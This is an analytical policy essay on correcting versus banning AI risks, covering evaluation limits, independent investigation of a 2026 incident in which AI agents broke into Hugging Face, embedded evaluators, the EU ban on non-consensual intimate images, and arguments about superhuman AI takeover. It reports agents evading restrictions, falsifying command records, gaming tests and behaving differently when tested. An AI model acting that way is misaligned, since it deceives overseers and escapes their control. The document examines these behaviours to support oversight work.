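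These models are now old, but the problem has continued. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Models also exploit loopholes in tests. Even without such behaviour, a good result in one setting may mean little in another, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results are less certain when researchers test several agents together than when they test one model.

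Institutions can look at records of real activity instead, but agents may alter those too. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face intrusion and found falsified records of commands in about 7 per cent of the agents' transcripts (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). All the falsifications they noticed were small experiments and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

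The agents had made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, which often stated plainly what they were trying to do. Investigators will lose this source of evidence if future models reason in ways that people cannot follow, or learn to hide their intentions. According to the website of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, its chief executive told the US Senate in October that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse. Apollo's business depends on concern about this problem, so its warning needs independent confirmation, but an institution would still be unwise to rely on written reasoning alone.

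### Staff, access and the power to insist

The GPT-5.5 case shows that institutions need more than expertise. AISI's staff were skilled enough to break the safeguards, but they also needed access to the final version, time to test it, and a way to delay the release until they had finished.

Public bodies differ in how they get such access. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* was still calling for a federal law to formally authorise CAISI. The European Commission's AI Office is in a stronger position because the Commission's powers under the AI Act do not depend on a company's consent.

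A company may voluntarily share a model earlier and more openly with an institute that cannot fine it, just as pilots told NASA what they would not tell the FAA. But the company can also end a voluntary arrangement, or allow too little time for a test that might delay an important product. Governments could preserve this openness and reduce these risks by letting one body receive confidential information and giving another the power to act when a company refuses to cooperate.

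The Hugging Face investigation gives some idea of the resources needed for a single serious case. Wijk and his two colleagues received about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. If each contained only a million tokens (the word fragments that models process), the full set would contain roughly a billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to finish them.

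The investigators therefore used AI agents to analyse the material, using about $400,000 of computing over six days. OpenAI provided the credits and raised its usual limits on how fast outsiders could use them. A public institute with excellent staff but no computing budget could not have done this work without help from the company it was investigating.

### What METR and Redwood were allowed to see

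Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt was Redwood Research's chief scientist. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and published their report on 26 August. Their work took far less time than the investigation into Uber's fatal crash, although they had far fewer questions to answer.

The assessors' access was generous in some ways. OpenAI gave them unredacted transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment for the assessment.

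OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts (some duplicates), selected by a broader search for agents that had used the message board. The extra visits led them to revise their report substantially, so ending the investigation after two days would have produced a poorer account.

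They also checked whether OpenAI's selection was complete. They took 100 random messages, tried to find the agent that wrote each one, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. This is a good model for other investigators, because they tested part of the developer's assurance instead of relying on it.

But Wijk and colleagues were limited to seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and how they reasoned. They could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. OpenAI could remove any confidential information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It removed some details of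 how the main model was trained and used, to protect its intellectual property.

The team could confirm the detection step of the corrective loop and part of the diagnosis, but not the correction. OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the failed safeguards and says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. CrowdStrike's involvement is a useful check, but OpenAI had engaged the company as an adviser, so it is less independent than an unpaid investigator.

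The investigators' reliance on AI analysis was a further weakness. The analysing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack. The analysing agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and they often accepted the attacking agents' view of events. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have detected them. In future cases, investigators could at least repeat the analysis with a model from a different developer and compare the results.

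### Employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. These embedded evaluators would work inside a company for a longer period instead of testing a finished model from outside.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms.

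| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
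| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

These are useful projects. METR, for example, can look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. But the assessors have much less freedom than an employee, who can usually ask a colleague in another team what happened last week. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation.

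Suppose an employee told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Readers might therefore learn that information was missing without learning what it was.

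Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article cites terms that the assessors themselves published. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. This is a fair defence of a trial programme, but the terms don't give assessors the employee-like access that was promised.

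A larger gap is in what the assessments cover. As thezvi points out, none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The Midas Project raised that question in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, and outsiders cannot settle it from public documents.

Access also depends on whether employees feel able to speak. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. Outsiders can't judge who is right, but other employees may well become more cautious either way. An agreement on access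 should therefore state what an employee may tell an evaluator without risking dismissal.

Anthropic has a different weakness, which is its financial ties to its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profit organisations that would use their own money.

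Anthropic has promised a business partner broad access, while OpenAI has given narrower access to specialist organisations, most of which have fewer commercial ties to it. A good evaluator would need both broad access and independence from developers. A levy on all frontier developers could pay for such evaluators. A public body would need to collect the money and choose the evaluators, so that no developer could reward a favourable report with another contract.

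### An independent investigation board

Embedded evaluators can look for problems before an accident, but someone also has to investigate afterwards. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Investigators would be able to run the models involved and study the training data, neither of which the Hugging Face team could do.

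This proposal still relies on companies to grant access. A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of America's National Transportation Safety Board. The reader suggested that if companies refused, a law could require them to submit to an investigation after any incident above a set level of severity. The suggestion is brief and lacks detail, but the comparison is helpful because aviation's investigators are separate from both the companies and the regulator.

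An AI investigation board would need the power to preserve evidence quickly. It could require companies to copy records before making repairs, so that evidence isn't lost as the agents' messages were in July. This would add little delay if the company had prepared for it. The board would also need permission to study trade secrets. It would have to keep them confidential and publish the causes of an accident in general terms.

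Cost seems a weak objection. If all 44 of METR's cases had needed as much computing as the Hugging Face investigation, the total would have been

44 × $400,000 = $17.6 million.

Most cases were probably much smaller. The board would have more trouble recruiting experts, since AI companies compete for the same people and can usually pay more. It would also be too slow to stop a failure in progress, so companies and regulators would still need the power to act before the board reported.

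### Education and strong institutions

Most countries have no frontier developer to investigate, and some lack a reliable regulator or court. In *Sustainable AI Safety?*, Aliman and colleagues considered two of the United Nations' development goals important for making their corrective strategy work: quality education (Goal 4) and peace, justice and strong institutions (Goal 16).

A parent who knows that a child's dose of medicine depends on weight may question a chatbot's answer, and a complaint will achieve little unless an official has the time and authority to deal with it. If education and strong institutions are preconditions for corrective loops, the loops will work worst in countries where people have the least protection from other sources. Governments there may need decades to build good schools and courts, even though a company can offer a new model in a day.

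Bengio and colleagues estimate that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 per cent does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Slower adoption gives governments some time to prepare, but it also means that researchers will find fewer recorded failures from these regions, and developers may not notice when a safeguard fails in a local language. In a foreword to their report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, says that AI safety in the Global South is closely tied to institutional readiness.

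Countries with weak institutions can benefit from corrections made elsewhere. If a European regulator forces a company to fix a chatbot that runs on the company's servers, users in Malawi may get the fixed version too. This doesn't help with faults that appear only in Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language. Several countries could fund a regional institute to test models in local languages and collect complaints, but each country would still need someone who can act on the institute's warnings. Wealthy countries also struggle to act on warnings, as Australia's slow handling of OpenAI's email about Medicare showed.

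Aliman and colleagues also considered how AI could help countries reach the UN goals. A health ministry with few inspectors might use it to sort thousands of complaints and find a pattern nobody had time to look for. But if the inspectors rely on the software's summaries, they may get worse at noticing what it misses.

### Can AI weaken the loop itself?

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that the most serious effect of AI may be to make institutions worse at noticing and correcting mistakes. People come to trust an AI system that is usually right, so they check it less. They then find fewer of its errors, which makes the system look even more reliable. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should.

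They also worry about "fictional human oversight", where a person officially reviews each decision but lacks the time, evidence or authority to reject it. The Dutch caseworkers who use the welfare program could be in this position. Kasneci and Kasneci add that AI-generated text may gradually fill the sources people use to check facts, so that a reviewer looking for independent confirmation finds the same error in text generated by another AI.

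The argument is plausible, but only parts of it rest on data. Kasneci and Kasneci cite experiments showing that people often accepted wrong AI recommendations, and that explanations did not reliably help them judge when to trust the system. They also cite evidence that models trained repeatedly on AI-generated data can lose rare but important information. From these results they infer that whole institutions could lose the ability to correct errors. They present no measurements of an institution before and after it adopted AI, and they describe their paper as a perspective, not an estimate of how common the problem is.

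The Hugging Face investigation supports both sides. The investigators had to trust analysis they could not fully check, as Kasneci and Kasneci would expect, but without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had. The effect on an institution probably depends on what AI replaces. If it replaces careful human review, errors may become harder to find, but if nobody was reading the records before, even unreliable analysis could reveal some errors.

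Institutions could measure how AI assistance affects their own reviewers. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest planting known errors and recording how many the reviewers find. The pharmacy could hide 20 wrong doses each month among the test conversations that its pharmacist checks with an AI assistant, while a colleague checks similar conversations without one. If the pharmacist finds 18 in January and 11 in December, and her colleague's results stay the same, the assistant is probably weakening her review. The pharmacy's approval rate would not reveal this, because it could be high either because the chatbot makes few errors or because the reviewer has stopped reading the conversations.

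## How does correction differ from prohibition, and when is a ban better?

If its reviewers kept missing wrong doses, the pharmacy could stop its chatbot from discussing medicines. A legislature could forbid every company to offer a chatbot that discusses them. Parents would then be safe from the chatbot's mistakes, but they would lose the correct answers it gives at three in the morning.

A ban and a corrective loop could both protect the same child, but they depend on different things.

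| | Prohibition | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| What people must know beforehand | That the harm outweighs the benefit, and how to define what they forbid | That they will notice a failure and still be able to repair it |
| Who bears the cost of a mistake | People who would have benefited | People harmed before the correction takes effect |
| What people learn | Little about how the system performs in use | How the system fails in practice |
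| What they can undo | The law, although lost skills and companies may not return | The product, but not a death or the copies people have downloaded |

People who rely on correction are predicting that they will survive a system's failure and find a remedy, even though correction can look more modest than a ban because nobody has to predict how the system will fail. If they are wrong, their mistake is at least as serious as that of a legislature that bans something harmless.

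Some of these harms are easier to see than others. If a chatbot recommends an adult dose for a child, the parents and a doctor will probably find out. If a ban stops a chatbot from warning a parent that two cold remedies contain the same drug, nobody records the ban as a cause of the overdose. Officials who count only recorded harm may therefore ban too much. They may also ban too little when a product's victims are hard to identify, as they were when Vioxx caused heart attacks.

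Some learning can continue under a ban. Researchers can study the banned system in a laboratory if the law exempts them, and a country that bans it can observe what happens in one that allows it.

### Too early to know, too late to act

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive. For example, fuel companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. When governments started to remove it in the 1970s, refineries and millions of engines had been designed for it. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021.

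Like Aliman and her co-authors, Collingridge was influenced by Popper. He responded to the dilemma by recommending decisions that people can easily reverse. A hospital that buys an AI system for reading scans could follow this advice by continuing to train radiologists, so that it can still switch the system off in ten years. The dilemma could instead be an argument for early bans, while they are easy to impose.

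The history of leaded petrol also provides the strongest objection to Collingridge. Doctors warned publicly about lead poisoning in 1925, so the main obstacle was an industry that wanted to sell the product, not ignorance. Governments eventually removed the lead, which shows that they can control even an entrenched technology. The dilemma is therefore a tendency with many exceptions. His advice is still sound, because more people also stand to lose money from a correction as a technology spreads.

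The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought governments relied too much on early action. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted anticipation, or preventing predicted dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear and to recover from them. Money spent on a wrong prediction is mostly wasted, but wealth, general knowledge and spare capacity help against dangers that nobody predicted. He also criticised the demand that new things be proved safe before anyone tries them, because people discover what is safe partly by trying things. Early anaesthetics killed some patients, but if they had been banned until proved safe, all the other patients would have had to undergo surgery awake.

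The main difficulty with Wildavsky's view is that trial and error works only if people survive the errors. It is also unfair if some people suffer the errors and others benefit from the lessons. Wildavsky accepted that anticipation makes sense for dangers that people understand and can predict well. But his rule helps little with dangers that people understand poorly and might not survive, and the dispute about the most advanced AI concerns that kind of danger.

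### How Europe came to ban AI-generated intimate images

A legislature can also ban something because correction has failed. On 2 December 2026, the European Union began applying a ban on AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

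| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Tools for making such images start to become popular |
| 2020 | Aliman and colleagues record deepfake pornography, including cases thought to involve children |
| February 2025 | The AI Act's first eight bans apply, and none covers intimate images |
| November 2025 | The European Commission proposes changes to the Act, without such a ban |
| Around the turn of 2026 | The chatbot Grok generates sexualised images of real people on the social network X |
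| March 2026 | The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each propose a ban |
| 7 May 2026 | They reach a political agreement |
| July 2026 | The amendment is adopted, published and enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban applies |

The harm was already large when legislators acted. People had downloaded apps for making deepfake pornography hundreds of millions of times, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), and Grok had contributed to millions of non-consensual images, some showing minors. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, links the ban to international outrage over Grok. One of the fake images showed Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini.

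About nine years passed between the first popular tools and the ban, but only about nine months between the March 2026 proposals and its application, so most of the delay came before legislators decided to act. Grok allowed such images only briefly, but that was long enough to cause enormous harm.

Europe already had rules for removing illegal content from online platforms. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said removing images after the harm was far from enough, according to the Romanian news report *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the ban's architects in the European Parliament, told Entrevue that he wanted to tackle the technology "instead of reprimanding platforms". As a corrective loop, legislators identified the availability of the tools as the fault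 and changed the rule to address it.

Aliman and colleagues were less hopeful in 2020 about stopping the tools. They thought that preventing the private creation of such images would, in the long run, be as impossible as preventing sexual fantasies. The comparison is weak because making these images, unlike fantasizing, requires software. Many people who make them depend on an app store or a search engine, which regulators can pressure. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer is much harder to stop.

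Nine of the ten most popular websites of this kind in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect, according to a count by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation reported by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act. The Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta that day what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

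A count on the first day can't show whether the ban will work. Agora could repeat the count every few months, and governments could survey people about whether anyone has made such images of them. If the websites close but the number of victims stays the same, the users have probably moved to other tools, and legislators will need to change the rule again.

### Permanent bans, pauses and conditional permission

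According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European rule bars companies from offering a system intended for making such images. It also bars them from offering a general-purpose system if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the images with it and the company has not taken reasonable technical precautions.

An app built to undress people in photographs is permanently banned because no version of it is legal. A general image generator, however, may stay on the market if it has adequate safeguards.

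Conditional permission lets companies offer a useful product once they have made it safe. It suits systems with both good and bad uses, provided that a regulator can check the safeguards. A permanent ban is simpler to enforce and makes sense when no plausible safeguard or discovery would make the activity acceptable, as is probably true of using AI to make nude images of a colleague without her consent.

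A temporary pause is useful when people expect to learn something that will change the decision. OpenAI's pauses in 2026, for example, gave its staff time to look for weaknesses and repair them. Whoever orders a pause should state what people will do during it and what evidence will end it. Otherwise the pause may end before anyone has learned anything useful, or become a permanent ban without anyone deciding that it should.

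Europe's earlier bans show how narrow a prohibition can be. Psychologists had long doubted that software can read people's emotions from their faces, and Aliman and colleagues noted in 2020 that others had called for a ban. The AI Act has forbidden emotion detection in workplaces and schools since February 2025, but not everywhere, according to Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025). The Act also forbids police to use cameras to identify people in public in real time, with exceptions for threats such as terrorism. Legislators had to decide which uses of these technologies were bad enough to forbid, and the technologies remained legal.

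### The argument that humanity has only one chance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, want a much broader prohibition. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for an international ban on developing superhuman AI, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. Their argument has four main premises:

1. If research continues, somebody will eventually build superhuman AI.
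2. Developers train AI systems without understanding in detail how they work, so they cannot reliably give such a system the goals they intend.
3. A superhuman AI with other goals would take resources that people need to live, and nobody could stop it.
4. Before the first such system exists, researchers can test their safety methods only on weaker systems, which could not defeat humanity if they tried.

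The first three premises imply that the first serious failure would kill everyone, so nobody would be left to run a corrective loop. The fourth implies that researchers could not have tested their methods beforehand under the conditions that matter. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superhuman AI until people know far more than they do now. A ban in one country would not be enough, because a failure anywhere would affect everyone.

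The inference is strong, and people disagree mainly about the premises. If the premises are true, good incident reporting after the event is worthless, and even a modest probability that they are true would justify great caution.

Critics can answer the fourth premise by arguing that failures do not jump from harmless to fatal. OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions in 2026 and broke into another company, but the failure was not fatal and people could investigate it. Near misses like this reveal weak safeguards while people can still repair them. Developers can also release systems in stages, first to a few testers and then to more users, and stop if something goes wrong. Researchers can study deception in weaker models and use what they learn to design tests for stronger ones. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, most of the lessons should carry over.

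Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the most important difference cannot appear in such tests. A system too weak to escape human control may behave well because it would gain nothing by trying. A stronger system with the same goals might behave differently once it could succeed. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers test thoroughly on the ground but cannot reach if it fails in space. Fan and colleagues found that some models behave more safely when they recognise a test, which gives this reply some support, although those models were not planning a takeover.

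Staged release also fails to limit what a system can do inside the company that built it, since it only restricts who can use the system. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test.

Small steps can also add up to a large risk. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 2 per cent chance of a failure that nobody can correct. The chance of at least one such failure in ten generations is

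1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%.

Nobody knows the real figure, but the calculation shows that gradual progress is safe only if people learn enough at each step to reduce the risk of the next.

The rejoinder shows only that lessons from weaker systems might not carry over, not that they won't. Engineers who test a small model of a bridge can trust the results because they have a theory of how forces change with size. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a system's goals change as it becomes more capable. Until they have one, good behaviour by a weak agent gives little assurance about a strong one, though an escape by a weak agent still shows that its barriers are inadequate.

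### Slow spread and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view of AI that the one-chance argument depends on. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because hospitals, banks and governments need time to reorganise their work around it. They also distinguish an AI system's ability from its power to affect the world, which depends partly on the access people give it, however capable the system is. This challenges the third premise, since people could withhold that access or take it back.

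Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks from AI and recover from them. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted developers, partly because the restriction would be hard to enforce. It would also leave society dependent on those few developers, so one compromised model could cause damage everywhere.

Their point about spread applies well to a bank, which can stop using a faulty system and return to its old procedures. It is less reassuring about research inside AI companies. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face without slow adoption by the wider economy, and they obtained access that nobody had meant to give them. People therefore cannot count on limiting an AI's power by deciding not to grant it, though the incident doesn't show that an AI could take over the world.

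### Why Aliman and colleagues oppose research bans

One of Aliman and colleagues' two main arguments against banning research is that malicious people would ignore the ban. This matters most for research on attacks, because the people who stopped would be those looking for weaknesses to repair. Aliman and colleagues therefore want governments to support researchers who imitate criminals, and to recruit people with unusual backgrounds before criminal groups do.

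The argument that malicious people will ignore a ban has limits. Laws against theft reduce stealing even though thieves ignore them. A ban on research can also work against malicious people if the research needs thousands of expensive chips and a large staff, which are hard to hide. The argument is much stronger for deepfakes, which one person can make at home, than for the largest training runs.

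The second argument concerns Type II AI, a hypothetical kind that could consciously create and understand explanations. Aliman and colleagues warn that banning it could reduce requisite variety, because society would have fewer kinds of mind and therefore fewer ways to respond to new problems.

This argument fits badly with the rest of their theory. Aliman and colleagues say that people could not control a Type II AI and should give it rights similar to those of humans. If one turned out to be hostile, its makers could not steer it or simply switch it off as they would a faulty chatbot. Creating it might therefore be irreversible, which is a good reason to forbid it, at least until people understand the consequences. Aliman and colleagues hope to agree on values with a Type II AI, but this would require the AI to choose to cooperate.

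### Restrictions weaken as abilities spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more practical reason for caution about bans, which is that training a model with a given capability gets cheaper and more developers do it. The paper cites an estimate that the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3.

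If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a system that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years and $100,000 in six. A government could watch a few large companies, but watching every small business and private individual would be impractical and intrusive. That rate comes from one claim about one model, so it can't be treated as a general rate, but costs are clearly falling.

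Restrictions on a system's abilities also block good uses. For example, a company that removes knowledge of viruses from its model may hinder a terrorist, but it will also hinder medical students. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to adapt as well, by reducing the harm from abilities that have already spread. They describe three ways to do so, and an attack on a power grid illustrates all of them:

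- People can avoid the harmful use. Governments can agree to pursue and prosecute the attackers, which makes an attack less attractive.
- They can defend against it. Engineers can use AI to find and repair weaknesses in the grid before an attacker finds them.
- They can remedy the damage. Hospitals can install backup power, and cities can practise restarting the grid.

Adaptation requires people to identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure the results, then start again. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to keep doing this. Their cycle closely resembles a corrective loop, but it focuses on changing society rather than the AI system.

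Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restrictions. Restricting the newest systems can give defenders time, because they may get access to a powerful tool before criminals can afford one. Bernardi and colleagues also accept that adaptation may come too late if damage is permanent.

Falling costs would make a ban on superhuman AI harder to enforce each year. But if the one-chance argument is right, adaptations such as backup power for hospitals would not help against an AI that nobody could stop. Yudkowsky and Soares propose international control of advanced chips and limits on research that makes training cheaper. Their ban would have to slow the fall in costs that Bernardi and colleagues describe. This would be extremely difficult, although governments could start with the few companies that make advanced chips.

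### Artificial stupidity or eternal creativity?

People could limit what advanced AI can do instead of banning it. Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy proposed this in 2018 under the name "artificial stupidity". They reasoned that once AI matches humans at a task, it tends to far surpass them soon after, and that people might then lose control of it. They concluded that designers should restrict a system's memory, speed and computing power so that it does not greatly exceed a person, and could even build in human biases.

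Companies already do something similar for other reasons. Video game makers weaken computer opponents so that players can win, and Google had its telephone assistant Duplex say "hmm" and "uh" to sound natural.

Aliman and colleagues contrast this with their own long-term approach, "eternal creativity". They would let AI abilities grow while trying to increase human creativity, because society will always need new solutions to new problems. They see the fundamental difference as the one between Type I and Type II systems, not speed or memory, where people could use technology to catch up. Yampolskiy is also a co-author of this paper, and it leaves open which approach, if either, will work.

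A limit at human level is hard to define. Even a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, so designers would need a separate limit for every task. Limiting each system also would not limit what a group of them could do. A thousand AIs with ordinary human abilities could divide up a problem and work on it day and night, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had learned to cooperate.

Eternal creativity depends on defenders improving at least as fast as the dangers grow. If better tools help attackers more than defenders, increasing everyone's abilities will make society less safe. Aliman and colleagues offer no evidence about which side would gain more. They also assume that people can control Type I AI however capable it becomes, which looks optimistic after the failures of 2026.

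People can combine correction and prohibition by limiting particular abilities or kinds of access. For example, a medical AI could be as good as possible at reading scans but unable to send messages. Such a limit is easier to define and test than a cap at general human ability, and it preserves far more of AI's benefits.

### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

A government can set a minimum safety standard for AI instead of banning it or leaving its development unrestricted. It then has to decide whether the standard applies to the company that develops a general-purpose model, the business that adapts it, or both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a weak standard can reduce safety if it applies only to the business that adapts the model.

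In the simplest version, a developer first brings a model to safety level a. A business such as the pharmacy then raises it to a final level b. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals b, and the two companies share it. Safety becomes more expensive the more of it a company adds, so the developer pays a² and the pharmacy pays (b − a)². If they split the revenue equally, their profits are

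developer: b/2 − a²

pharmacy: b/2 − (b − a)².

Without a rule, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. That happens at 0.25 for each, so the final level is 0.5.

Now suppose the government requires the pharmacy to reach a safety level of 0.49. The developer can skip safety work entirely, because it knows the pharmacy has to reach the standard anyway. The pharmacy barely makes a profit but still prefers that to leaving the market. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, and the developer makes more money.

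| Minimum standard | Developer's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Pharmacy's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Pharmacy must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Pharmacy must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and pharmacy 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With equal shares, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 for the pharmacy alone lowers safety, by as much as a quarter. A standard above 0.5 cannot lower safety because it is higher than the level the companies would have reached on their own. But if it applies only to the pharmacy, the developer can take all the benefit.

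When both companies must meet a suitable standard, safety doubles and both earn more than they would without a rule. Without a rule, both do too little because each receives only half the revenue from its own safety work. They might promise each other to do more, but the pharmacy could break its promise after the developer had done its share. The standard makes the promises credible, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

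Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard backfires however the companies divide the revenue, unless one company takes all of it. The same effects appear in simulations where companies choose performance as well as safety.

These results depend on the assumptions that customers can recognise safety and will pay for it, that a single number describes safety, and that costs rise with the square of the safety a company adds. The regulator is also assumed to measure safety perfectly and to set penalties so strict that nobody breaks the rule. The simplest version has one developer and one business, so the pharmacy cannot punish a careless developer by buying from a competitor. If customers did not care about safety, the companies would do no safety work without a rule, and even a weak standard would be an improvement.

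Laufer and colleagues do not test the model against a real regulation, but it is still a good reason to check what a developer will stop doing when a new duty falls on its customers. Europe's ban on intimate images avoids part of this problem because it applies both to companies that provide such systems and to organisations that use a system for that purpose.

### When a ban is better

The choice between a ban and correction depends mainly on five conditions.

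| Condition | Favours correction | Favours a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | People can repair or compensate for most of the harm | The harm is permanent |
| Speed of spread | Harm grows slowly compared with the lag | Harm grows faster than institutions can respond |
| Detectability | Failures are easy to notice | Failures stay hidden, but the forbidden activity is easy to find |
| Enforceability | Many people could break a ban unnoticed | A few visible companies or suppliers control the activity |
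| Value forgone | The activity has large benefits | The activity has few benefits, or people can get them another way |

A simple inequality shows how the conditions interact. Let H be the harm people expect if nobody corrects anything, c the share of it that correction would prevent, and V the value of the good uses. A ban stops a share s of the remaining harm and a share g of the good uses. It is worth having if

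s × (1 − c) × H > g × V.

Reversible, slow and visible harm makes c large. An enforceable ban makes s large.

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot would cause 100 units of harm without correction, and correction prevents 95 per cent of it. The chatbot's good uses are worth 20 units. A ban that stops 90 per cent of use would prevent 4.5 of the remaining 5 units of harm but lose 18 units of value, so correction is better. Now suppose an app that undresses people would cause the same harm, and its legitimate uses are worth 1 unit. Correction prevents only 20 per cent of the harm, because victims can't make everyone delete an image. A ban that stops only 30 per cent of use would still prevent 24 of the remaining 80 units of harm and lose 0.3 units of value, so the ban is better.

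These numbers are invented, and the inequality leaves out the cost of enforcement. It also adds up gains and losses as if they fell on the same people. A legislature might reasonably refuse to let many users' convenience outweigh one child's death.

But the comparison does show that a ban doesn't have to stop everyone. Evasion, a common objection to bans, matters much more when a ban stops good uses and leaves the bad ones. A ban on research into attacks could do that, because honest researchers would obey it and criminals would not.

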